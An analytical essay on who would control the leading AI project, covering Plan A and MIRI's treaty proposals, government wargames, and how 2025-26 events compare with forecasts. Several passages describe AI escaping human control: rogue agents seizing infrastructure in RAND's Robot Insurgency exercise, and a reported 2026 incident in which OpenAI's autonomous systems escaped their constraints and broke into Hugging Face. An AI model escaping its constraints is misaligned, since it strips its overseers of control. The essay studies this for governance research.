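A secret project might tempt China even if it is likely to fail. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China wins by signing the deal and cheating whatever happens, because the deal slows the Americans down. But China gets that benefit by signing honestly too, so cheating makes sense only if the secret project adds enough to justify the risk that the Americans find it. The team considers it very likely that the Americans would find a project this large. By 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring have made both governments confident that no such project exists.

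### What happens if the deal breaks

Plan A could make a later race more dangerous. For years the two countries keep building data centres while restricting what companies may do with them. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could use all of that compute at once. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the resulting race to superintelligence would be much faster than if the countries had never made a deal.

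How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Forethought points out that if the ordinary race was almost certain to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a sudden takeoff, and the chance of extinction was only 10%, Plan A would have created the danger it was meant to avoid.

The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side builds its newest data centres where the other can reach them. A government that leaves the deal would then lose the computers it needs to win the race. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia, for example. One reader objected that Mongolia's grid can supply only about two gigawatts. The AI Futures Project replied that the new data centres would need new power stations wherever they were, so the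 two countries might as well build both there.

Plan A resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, and its team agreed to credit that proposal after Hendrycks complained. The main difference is that both governments in Plan A deliberately make themselves vulnerable, which should make deterrence more reliable but the agreement harder to win support for.

### No rule for settling disagreements

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A is only half of an agreement. The plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and could destroy it, but barely covers how they would decide what companies may use the compute for.

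The essay's main example is a dispute set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills while people are using it. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine the safety tests, because regulators study a model before its release and the model would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain, trade threats and yell until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. In general, practices become illegal when a majority of countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe.

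The critic argues that treaties normally exist to replace this sort of contest. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, accept a dispute procedure whose results can differ from what the stronger country could have forced on the weaker one. Under Plan A, two leaders who can't agree have no option between arguing and destroying much of both economies. The critic also doubts that a procedure could easily be added later, because with only two main parties there is no majority, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

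The AI Futures Project replied to the essay that it had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had made the best choice, and it invited the critic to suggest a better procedure. It also argued that openness and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement on the present even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. *Total research transparency would be nice* likewise treats openness as the main way the regime's rules get decided. When everyone can see a company's research, outsiders can raise the alarm, and governments have to argue about the same facts.

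This is a fair answer to the claim that Plan A is worse than nothing, but it is less convincing as a reason for a government to sign. The critic replied that the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, while the power each government would give its rival is concrete. A president might also worry that China would destroy both countries' compute for an unrelated reason, such as a belief that America's economy depended on it more. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the equivalent signal for AI would be a consensus among experts, who often disagree.

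In November 2025, MIRI proposed a more elaborate agreement. It would also rest on a coalition led by the United States and China, but it would stop dangerous AI development instead of managing it. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of *AI 2027*'s figure for GPT-4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Governments would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The proposal includes the full text of a treaty, under which an executive council would make decisions for the members.

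| Question | Plan A | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What may companies train? | Anything below a ceiling that rises until the mid-2030s | Only models well below those of 2025 |
| May they publish their research? | They have to | Not if it is dangerous |
| Who settles disputes? | Leaders, by bargaining | An executive council |
| When does it end? | Around 2040, when AI systems take over some powers | When people can build superintelligence safely |

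A council gives governments somewhere to take a dispute before they threaten each other, but either of the two great powers can still refuse to comply. MIRI's council would probably have an easier job than Plan A's, because it would mostly enforce a fixed limit. Under Plan A, the governments have to agree again every time they raise the limit, and every increase could help one country's companies more than the other's.

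Under MIRI's approach, everyone would forgo the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades. MIRI accepts this and acknowledges that the agreement would also sacrifice America's lead and could give authoritarian governments new opportunities. The AI Futures Project says that a plan of this kind might even be better than its own. Its main worry is that the pause would break down before anyone had used the time well.

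### Evidence that people explain away

Another critic accepts that Plan A makes cheating visible but doubts that the people in charge would respond properly to it. Somebody has to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or a secret project, and whether a company's safety argument is sound. Plan A's appendix on how the plan could fail includes many cases of poor judgment, in which regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve a system because they want it to succeed, or a leader persuades himself that it is time to break the limits.

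A defender of the plan would say that it relies on incentives, and that a government has little to gain from leaving a deal if it would lose its data centres. The critic answers that incentives work best when people can count what the other side is doing, and do less to stop an honest official from reading ambiguous evidence to suit himself. The critic wants leaders and regulators to commit publicly to standards such as telling the truth when it hurts them and repairing the harm they cause.

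The diagnosis is better than the remedy, because a leader who can explain away an alarm can probably explain away a promise too. Plan A's openness offers some protection, since foreign regulators and independent researchers would see the same evidence and have different reasons to misread it. But they can't make a government act on it, and the lack of a procedure for disputes is again the problem.

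### Whether the two governments would want this deal

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that countries can share an interest without having a bargain that both sides have reason to keep. The United States and China might both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the ceiling and who inspects facilities with military links. In his view, Plan A avoids this problem by giving China much of what it would want. The scenario can do this because its rules have America make only good choices, but a real president would have to defend those concessions at home.

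China might not want the deal either. The critic who asked about disputes puts the American lead at about eight months and isn't sure it will grow. China is ahead in batteries, electricity production and industrial robots, among other things. A confident Chinese government might see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. The AI Futures Project conceded that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't realise that a few months could be decisive. It added that the Americans would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally wants one more.

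That reply implies that a tie is possible only under narrow conditions. The side that is behind wants one, but the leader has to be frightened enough to agree. A leader with a large lead may prefer to win, and if the lead is small, both sides may expect to win.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario treats China as a single actor. Plan A would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer, but it could weaken the leaders who have to sign it. Another reader answered that those leaders would lose even more if the Americans reached superintelligence first. This is true only if the leaders believe the Americans are about to get there.

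The two governments might also find a version of the deal that suits them better. Inspectors need to see what the chips are doing, and by the 2030s most businesses and politicians rely on AI for advice. The plan lets some consumers use AI without a record, but limits how much compute can run this way. A commenter on the *Is it Actually a Deal?* essay asked why the United States and China wouldn't agree to drop the privacy rules. More generally, the governments carrying out any plan that spreads power could agree on a similar plan that leaves them with more of it.

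The AI Futures Project answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are much less dangerous than one dictator. It also said its plan could work with far more private use. Both points are reasonable, but the inspections protect each government only from the other. Citizens and smaller countries would have to rely on open research, competing companies and elections, and the two governments could weaken all of these without breaking the limits on compute.

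## Control in wargames and official scenario sets

Critics of Plan A doubt that real leaders would make the choices it gives them. A scenario writer can have a president defer to a company, whereas a wargame designer has to let the person playing the president decide. The designer still chooses which roles to include, which limits who can end up in control.

Players in a wargame can't try a form of control that the available roles rule out, however likely it would be in reality. If everyone plays a government official, a company can refuse an order, hide a model or move its researchers abroad only if the facilitator makes it happen. If each company is a single team, its board can't dismiss its chief executive. If nobody plays the AI systems, they can seize power only if the rules include some chance of it.

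### States and companies at the same table

Intelligence Rising has roles for two states, the United States and China, and for companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. The games total almost 200 hours of play. Every two turns cover four years, after which the facilitator decides a US election with a dice roll that takes the state of the country into account.

Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power (military force) and cyber power. Teams do research to move up a four-level "technology tree". The top level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can keep their research and policy actions secret. A team that deploys a top-level system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. An unsafe system can ruin the ending, but it can't lie or bargain during the game as the AI systems do in *AI 2027*.

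Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the teams usually group themselves by country. The Chinese government and the Chinese company tend to spend most of their turns planning together at one table, although nobody tells them to. The American government, by contrast, spends the early turns persuading companies to join it and often has to offer something in return, such as favourable regulation. American companies also go behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

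The American side often sets up a public–private partnership as the game goes on. Nationalisation tends to come late and is more common in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that direct competition between states, which often requires nationalisation, occurs in "a large minority of games". But they count partnerships as nationalisation in that passage, so it is unclear from their estimate how often a government took over a company outright.

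The rules partly explain the difference between the two countries. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator makes the team pass extra checks, including one for opposition in Congress and one for the company's legal challenge. Because the designers built in these obstacles, the games aren't independent evidence that a takeover would be harder in the United States. The designers may well be right, though, and Cheng's *Soft Nationalization* predicts similar obstacles.

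The terms of the American partnerships are more informative because the players have to negotiate them. The company often keeps the final decision about deploying the most advanced AI, while the government keeps its armed forces ready to defend the project. This is company control, since the company's managers decide whether to use the model. The arrangement is closer to OpenBrain's position in the summer of 2027 than to the project Aschenbrenner expects, in which the government makes the final decisions.

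American teams very rarely invoke the Defense Production Act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this is because companies have so much economic and soft power by the late game. Some have research capacity and cash that match or exceed what the government can put into AI. This complicates jhallard's argument that a government could take over a lab without much damage if it waited until the lab had automated its staff's work. Waiting reduces the harm from researchers leaving, but in the games it also gives the company time to become strong enough to resist, so there may be no easy moment for a takeover. However, the designers partly determined how quickly companies gain power, so this is a possibility worth considering rather than a finding about real firms.

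No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. Facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games, and in at least ten games more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. This seems to count against the idea that a well-informed company would restrain itself. The format may partly explain their choices, because a team presumably gains nothing by waiting past the final turn. Some teams did pause development before anyone had reached the top level, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

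Joint control is also rare. Only a few games produce an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together. When the US and China sign one, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the players have put more effort into verification, but at least one party usually still cheats. This cheating supports Plan A's assumption that each government should expect the other to break the deal if it can. It is weaker evidence that Plan A would fail, because players who negotiate in the closing minutes of a game can't set up inspections of every data centre.

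Several teams often reach the top level on the final turn, so the game ends without a single leading project. In quite a few games, the side that is behind attacks the leader to stop it from reaching that level.

### Missing players

The designers tried adding other teams in the early, free-form games. Teams that did no advanced AI research and had no direct authority over those that did had very few options and didn't change the outcome much, so the later version has no separate team for Congress, the courts, a company's employees or its investors.

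This is sensible for a game that lasts an afternoon, but it removes most of the people who could replace a company's managers. In *AI 2027*, employee protests keep OpenBrain's chief executive in the job, and in jhallard's thought experiment researchers undermine a takeover by leaving. Neither would happen in Intelligence Rising unless a player or the facilitator thought of it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small startups, not the technology giants, were producing the best AI, but startups appear in the game only as outside shocks. The designers included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. Because one team represents both firms, the game can't show a conflict between a lab and its cloud provider over who decides what to train.

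Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. They tended to portray the Chinese government as consistent and responsible about AI safety, often more so than the American government. This portrayal could be accurate, or players who worry about AI could have given their own priorities to a government they knew less well.

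Players often objected to a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that the players may have been realistic about markets, but point out that the East India Company dominated territory and trade in the 1700s. If players won't take such an outcome seriously, they are unlikely to pursue it, and the games will make company control look less plausible than it is.

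The evidence for all these patterns comes from the game's three facilitators. Each listed recurring events, with the help of any records from their own games. They then grouped the items in a session led by a fourth author, who hadn't run the games. The three have similar backgrounds, and the paper gives few exact counts, so words like "often" are only a rough guide.

### Officials without the companies

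RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises called Day After AGI. Rich Girven says its team held 52 sessions in about a year, and describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The nine scenarios cover economic disruption, rogue AI and international crises, and include Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency.

In the best-documented version, the players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, then recommend what the president should do. The exercise can show whether officials think they have the powers and information they need, but not whether an AI company would obey them, because nobody plays one.

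*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are now seizing factories around the world.

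Players in every run wanted to shut down the machines that the agents might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They expected to need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and operate the machines. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, and in two runs players raised concerns about security and civil rights.

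Players also wanted to know who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate. To find out, the government would have to analyse an advanced AI model quickly. Many players noted that most people who can do this work in the private sector, so the government might need to partner with the AI labs. Smith and colleagues present this partly as a lack of capability, but it is also a lack of control. The president in *AI 2027* has the same problem in August, when he has to ask OpenBrain whether its systems are loyal.

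The players could assume that the labs would help. An executive in the room might have demanded protection from lawsuits first, or denied that the agents came from his company. The government would have had trouble threatening him, because some players in every run thought they would need more AI to defend against AI attacks, and they would have relied for it on the same industry they might want to restrain.

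Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts. All 11 participants in the fourth run had government experience, compared with one of 12 in the third. A former official's claim that the government lacks a certain power deserves more weight than the same claim from an analyst playing that official, who may not know that the power exists.

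Two Moonshots is the exercise that comes closest to the question of who should run the leading project. Players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims that it has already built AGI and asks the government for direct support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*.

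Players often recommended investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data, some of it classified. They also wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies and a way to check the companies' claims. A government takeover isn't among the main takeaways, even though the players faced roughly the situation that Aschenbrenner expects to lead to a national project.

This is some evidence that officials would not automatically choose nationalisation. But the designers had the company come to Washington and ask for help, which makes cooperation the obvious response. Players might have reacted differently to a company that concealed its breakthrough or refused to share it. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage already favoured an aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures. Others were more worried about safety and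 preferred an understanding with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantage.

Authority over companies seems to have mattered less in Viral Uplift, a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Taking over the company that trained the model doesn't help much once the virus has spread. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. One of the main questions was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The players' top priority was better disease surveillance, which a government can build without controlling an AI lab.

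### A government that backed the developer

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three RAND sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

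In the exercise, the government's funding of the developer made it harder for ministers to act against the company. Doing so would have meant admitting that they had supervised it badly, and would have damaged a company they considered a strategic asset. They also had no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they relied on the developer's own account of the risks.

A large shareholder or customer can therefore have a strong interest in believing the managers. This is a problem for soft nationalisation, which assumes that more ties to a company give the government more control. The officials saw that they could make public funding and contracts conditional on information about the model. A government would have to set those conditions before a crisis, because once it depends on the company's success, its threat to withdraw the money is less believable.

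In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run. The government loses its leverage because no company can recall the copies. An official who had spent the first turn securing control over the national champion would gain very little from that control.

The table compares the casts and the powers that players wanted or found hard to use.

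| Exercise | Who the players are | How the AI developer appears | Powers wanted or hard to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Two governments and two companies | As a team that can refuse or deceive | US nationalisation, which has to pass extra checks |
| Robot Insurgency | Senior US officials | As an outside source of expertise | Shutting down machines and analysing AI quickly |
| Two Moonshots | Advisers to the US president | As a company that asks for support | Checking companies' claims and a framework for working with them |
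| Viral Uplift | Officials, analysts and specialists | Mostly through what its models make possible | Better disease surveillance; players debated restricting models |
| European exercises | Cabinet members | As a national champion with government funding | Independent testing and a right to information |

The AI Futures Project's exercises are harder to compare with these. *AI 2027* doesn't list how many of the games that preceded it ended with a company, a committee, a government or the AI systems in control, so readers can't tell whether the Oversight Committee appeared regularly in play or came from the authors. Kokotajlo says that upheavals like those in the sequel happen quite often in his group's games. He has seen the games and may well be right, but it would help to know how many there were, who played and what the facilitator allowed.

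### Why counting the endings doesn't give the odds

If an American team tries to nationalise a company in 20 games and the facilitator gives each attempt a one-in-three chance, about seven will succeed. With a two-in-three chance, about 13 would succeed, even with the same players making the same decisions. The number of takeovers would therefore mostly reflect the facilitator's opinion of American politics.

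The starting point can have an even larger effect. AI agents escape human control in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because RAND gives its players that scenario, so the runs don't show that an escape is certain. The effect is less obvious in Intelligence Rising, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Players rarely overcame this disadvantage, and governments fell behind in most games. These results aren't evidence that real governments have the same disadvantage.

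The 43 games of Intelligence Rising provide less information than 43 separate experiments would, because the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons and recruited groups largely by word of mouth. Players also risk nothing, so a player's decision to attack a data centre to see what happens may be a poor guide to what a president would do if the war were real.

Games are much better at finding things nobody had thought of, because one example can be enough. If a player who used to do the job discovers that the committee has no way to order a shutdown, a lawyer can check whether that is true. A deal in which the company decides and the army stands guard is worth studying even if it came up only once. The same goes for misunderstandings. Players in Robot Insurgency favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If they thought China had attacked,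 they wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was to blame, they needed China's help quickly. A government that wrongly blamed China could make an enemy of a country whose help it needed.

Designers can also learn by changing one rule and rerunning the game. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players the ability to trace the attack quickly, to see how much it helps. A similar test for control would add an AI company's chief executive to the committee's meeting, or let an American team in Intelligence Rising nationalise a firm without the extra checks. If the players still left the company in charge, the legal obstacles would probably not be the main reason. The result would still apply only to people like those players, but it would be easier to interpret than a count of how games ended.

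### Scenario sets that begin with an owner

In a wargame or a story like *AI 2027*, control of the leading AI project changes as the plot develops. Some scenario sets instead specify at the start who owns AI or how concentrated its development is, then describe what would follow.

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios, several of which differ in how centralised AGI development is. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised, which could strengthen America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", it is centralised, and the United States gains power while others trail. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts several developers' work after a large-scale AI malfunction, leaving no leading project to control.

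These scenarios fit Aschenbrenner's view that concentrating the work would help the United States, but they don't test it, because their authors chose which outcomes to pair with which form of development. A scenario based on Forethought's argument that one large project might provoke China and lose the benefits of competition would be equally coherent. Development could also be centralised in a single dominant company instead of a national project. An official would want to know which it was, because a president can order a government laboratory to stop but might have to go to court to stop a company.

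The UK Government Office for Science also treats ownership as one of the uncertain factors it varies. This method requires considering more than one owner, which a single story about OpenBrain doesn't. Take-Off shows the limits of ownership as a variable, because a scenario can specify who owns a system without settling whose orders it follows.

Officials can use a scenario set like this to find policies that work only if one particular party controls the leading project. For example, a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests would be useful if private firms ran the project. It would do little if the government had moved the project to a secret site, because the officials running it would also decide what to publish. Planners who considered only company control might miss this weakness.

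Who controls the leading AI project matters less in some scenarios. In "Plateau", one of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. Whoever owns the best systems has a valuable business but not a decisive advantage over every government. Each of the five scenarios has two endings, to show that the same starting conditions can lead to different results.

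Countries without a leading AI project can use scenarios and wargames to prepare for dealing with whoever controls one. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on that day's discussions among people from government, universities and business. Canadian officials are unlikely to choose who controls the most advanced AI, but they can plan for control by an American company, a White House committee or a Chinese national project, and decide what they would need to ask of each while it still had a reason to bargain with them.

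## The predictions compared with what has happened

As of 4 December 2026, most of the dates forecasters had set for a change of control were still in the future. In *AI 2027*, the joint committee takes over in October 2027 and the American companies merge a month later. Aschenbrenner expects a government project in 2027 or 2028. The predictions that can already be checked concern smaller developments that would come before a change of control, such as defence contracts, the size of the leader's advantage and China's national project.

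### Predictions already due

*AI 2027* has the Department of Defense start contracting with OpenBrain in 2026. Anthropic won its first direct contract with the department a year earlier, in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In the scenario, OpenBrain and the department grow closer as the AI improves, whereas Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down in February 2026.

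The scenario's clearest miss is China. In the scenario, Beijing begins to merge its companies' AI work in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from August, concludes that this has apparently not happened. The team members say they aren't China experts but think they would probably have heard about it. They still consider 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's compute. One index puts the best Chinese models about four months behind, compared with six in the scenario, though the team suspects the real gap is larger. The Chinese government therefore had roughly the motive the scenario gives it and, as far as outsiders can tell, still didn't centralise. This is some evidence against the assumption that the country that is behind will centralise first, although China may just be doing so later than predicted.

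The race between American companies is also closer than predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the real lead at zero to two months. Several of the scenario's reasons for leaving a company in charge are strongest when one firm is well ahead. With rivals this close, the sequel in which the president chooses between companies may be a better guide.

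Security is behind schedule too. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are that secure, because they aren't yet secure against current AI agents, though they may protect their model weights better than their other systems. In both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, weak security leads the government to get involved, so the delay makes government involvement more likely, if anything.

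| Prediction | Its own date | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead | Late 2025 | Wrong; nearer zero to two months in early 2026 |
| The US defence department contracts with a leading AI company | 2026 | Right, and early |
| China starts to merge its companies' AI work | Mid-2026 | Apparently wrong |
| A joint committee runs the leading American company | October 2027 | Not due |
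| The president uses the DPA to merge American projects | November 2027 | Not due |
| The US government has its own AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Not due |

### What the graders measured

The AI Futures Project's grades of its predictions provide very little evidence about government. In February 2026 the team compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with the outcomes and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Those predictions covered test scores, revenue, company valuations, compute and the speed-up in research. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so the team averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

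In the part of the scenario that AI Futures graded in words, only one sentence mentions government, and it describes OpenBrain reassuring officials that its model will refuse malicious requests. The graders comment on how well real models can hack or help with bioweapons, but not on whether any company gave officials such an assurance. The finding that "Most qualitative predictions are on pace" is therefore almost no evidence of who will control the leading project.

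The August update raised the pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. At that pace, the 30 months from the scenario's publication to October 2027 would become 33 to 43 months, moving the joint committee to 2028. The calculation holds only if officials react to what AI can do. If they react to elections, budgets or quarrels with chief executives, slower AI progress might not delay them.

In the same update, the team says its biggest error was about public interest in AI. The survey it used shows no rise, although the team thinks people plainly care more about AI than they did a year earlier. *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (Khaleej Times, October 2026) reported that voters were pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI. In *AI 2027*, the public turns against OpenBrain after a leak in October 2027. The real pressure seems to have come about a year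 sooner, from publicly known accidents.

The team has also started to assume in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its documents had previously implied an allowance for such delays, though some team members assumed there would be none. The change makes the forecasts clearer, but grading the forecast dates later won't test any view about what governments will do.

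*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a political forecast, Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project. With about 18 months left until the end of 2027, it marked the prediction "Open", noting that national security agencies were more involved but that there was no project. It marked as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable advantage, because it estimated that two Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. A government has less reason to lock down a laboratory if its secrets are worth only a few months' lead.

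The other parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast are also open, and so far events don't point towards most of them:

- **A merger of the labs:** OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX still met the White House as separate companies on 3 December 2026.
- **Trillions from Congress:** The administration has been buying shares in companies without asking Congress. By a count from February 2026 it had committed about $10 billion, mostly for its stake in the chipmaker Intel.
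- **A coalition of democracies:** In November 2026 President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. An alliance to build AI together isn't regulation, but the remark doesn't suggest much appetite for sharing control.

Aschenbrenner expects the companies to join the project through defence contracts, so the government wouldn't need to use the Defense Production Act. Officials threatened to use the law in February 2026, 18 months before officials in the *AI 2027* scenario draw up a plan to use it.

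### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The threat came out of a negotiation over contract terms. The Department of War wanted to put Anthropic's model, Claude, on its own AI platform and use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its usage restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. In late February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that if it didn't concede, he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) or declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. Mondaq describes these as alternatives, but they are hard to reconcile, since using the DPA would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the supply chain declaration implies that it is a danger.

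Anthropic refused, and the government chose the second option. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The department then made two formal designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the supply chain designation before her was "illegal and baseless". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she found no credible threat behind the designation. She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to correct a basic misunderstanding of how the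 technology works.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. It upheld the designation because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might use them to stop the model from doing work the department considered necessary. The ruling covers defence work and doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the company had challenged the ruling by 13 November.

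This dispute was about the fourth question, whose orders the AI systems follow. The scenarios mostly treat that question as a future problem, but here it arose over an existing product. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the department began removing Claude from its systems. The government thereby gave up, at least for defence work, the kind of daily contact that gives officials in *AI 2027* their influence over OpenBrain.

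The appeals ruling may matter more than the original dispute. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court was satisfied that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models, and most write rules about what those models will refuse to do. The reasoning could therefore apply to other companies that argue with the department, although the judges also relied on facts particular to Anthropic, including occasions when Claude had refused government tasks.

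Kokotajlo and Lifland expect courts to be too slow to stop OpenBrain. The real courts were quick by ordinary standards, since Lin issued her first order four weeks after the announcement. Her final ruling took another five months, which would be a very long time during takeoff. But the cases differ, because the scenario's courts are slow to restrain a company, while the real courts had to restrain a government acting against one. An early order that preserves the status quo helps a company in that position a lot, because it leaves the company's managers in charge.

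The president also had less to lose than the one in *AI 2027*, whose advisers warn him not to damage the country's only clear leader. Hegseth gave Anthropic up to six months to help the department move to another supplier. The government risks less by making such a threat when several companies have similar models, so close competition may weaken each company against the government even if companies as a group remain in control.

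### Shares, and the return of a chief executive

The administration has talked most openly about change on the question of ownership. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, which Anthropic did not join, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) cites reports from July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering the government 5% of his company.

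The government that made these remarks does buy shares in companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, from December 2026, cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank. Earlier governments usually bought stakes during wars or crises and with lawmakers' approval, but this one has bought them without that approval. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Days later he announced that the government would get about 10% of the company, and said he had suggested the stake to the chief executive.

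A 5% stake wouldn't let the government decide what OpenAI trains. It could even make officials gentler with the company, as ministers were in RAND's European exercises when their government had funded the developer. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute made a similar point to CBS News, comparing the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

The most striking event concerns the fifth question, who can replace the managers. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, whose chips are central to AI development, removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged misconduct. It reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later. CBS News calls the White House instrumental in his return, while Mint reports the White House's lobbying as an allegation. Trump said he had felt very strongly about it and that Huang was vital to keeping America's lead over China. He then said it was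 "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, though no talks had taken place.

Nvidia supplies AI projects and doesn't run the leading one, so this is only indirect evidence. Still, the White House in *AI 2027* wants OpenBrain's chief executive out, but the real White House sided with a chief executive against his own board. No law or contract gave it a say in the matter. A chief executive who keeps his job through the president's support may find it hard to refuse the president.

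### Pauses, promises and a task force

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to pause some of their own work after incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems had escaped their constraints, starting with a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenBrain's executives face a similar choice in September 2027 and keep their most capable model running because a rival is two months behind. In Intelligence Rising, no team at the top level of the technology ever held back for safety. The real companies paused even though their rivals were at least as close as OpenBrain's. Race pressure is evidently weaker than those depictions suggest, at least for limited pauses that managers can end whenever they like. It probably helped that two competitors held back at around the same time.

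The government responded with an agreement in which companies supervise themselves. On 29 September the heads of leading technology companies signed a White House Accord that Trump called "morally binding". iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists the promises: strong internal controls to track what the models can do, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to watch over those teams.

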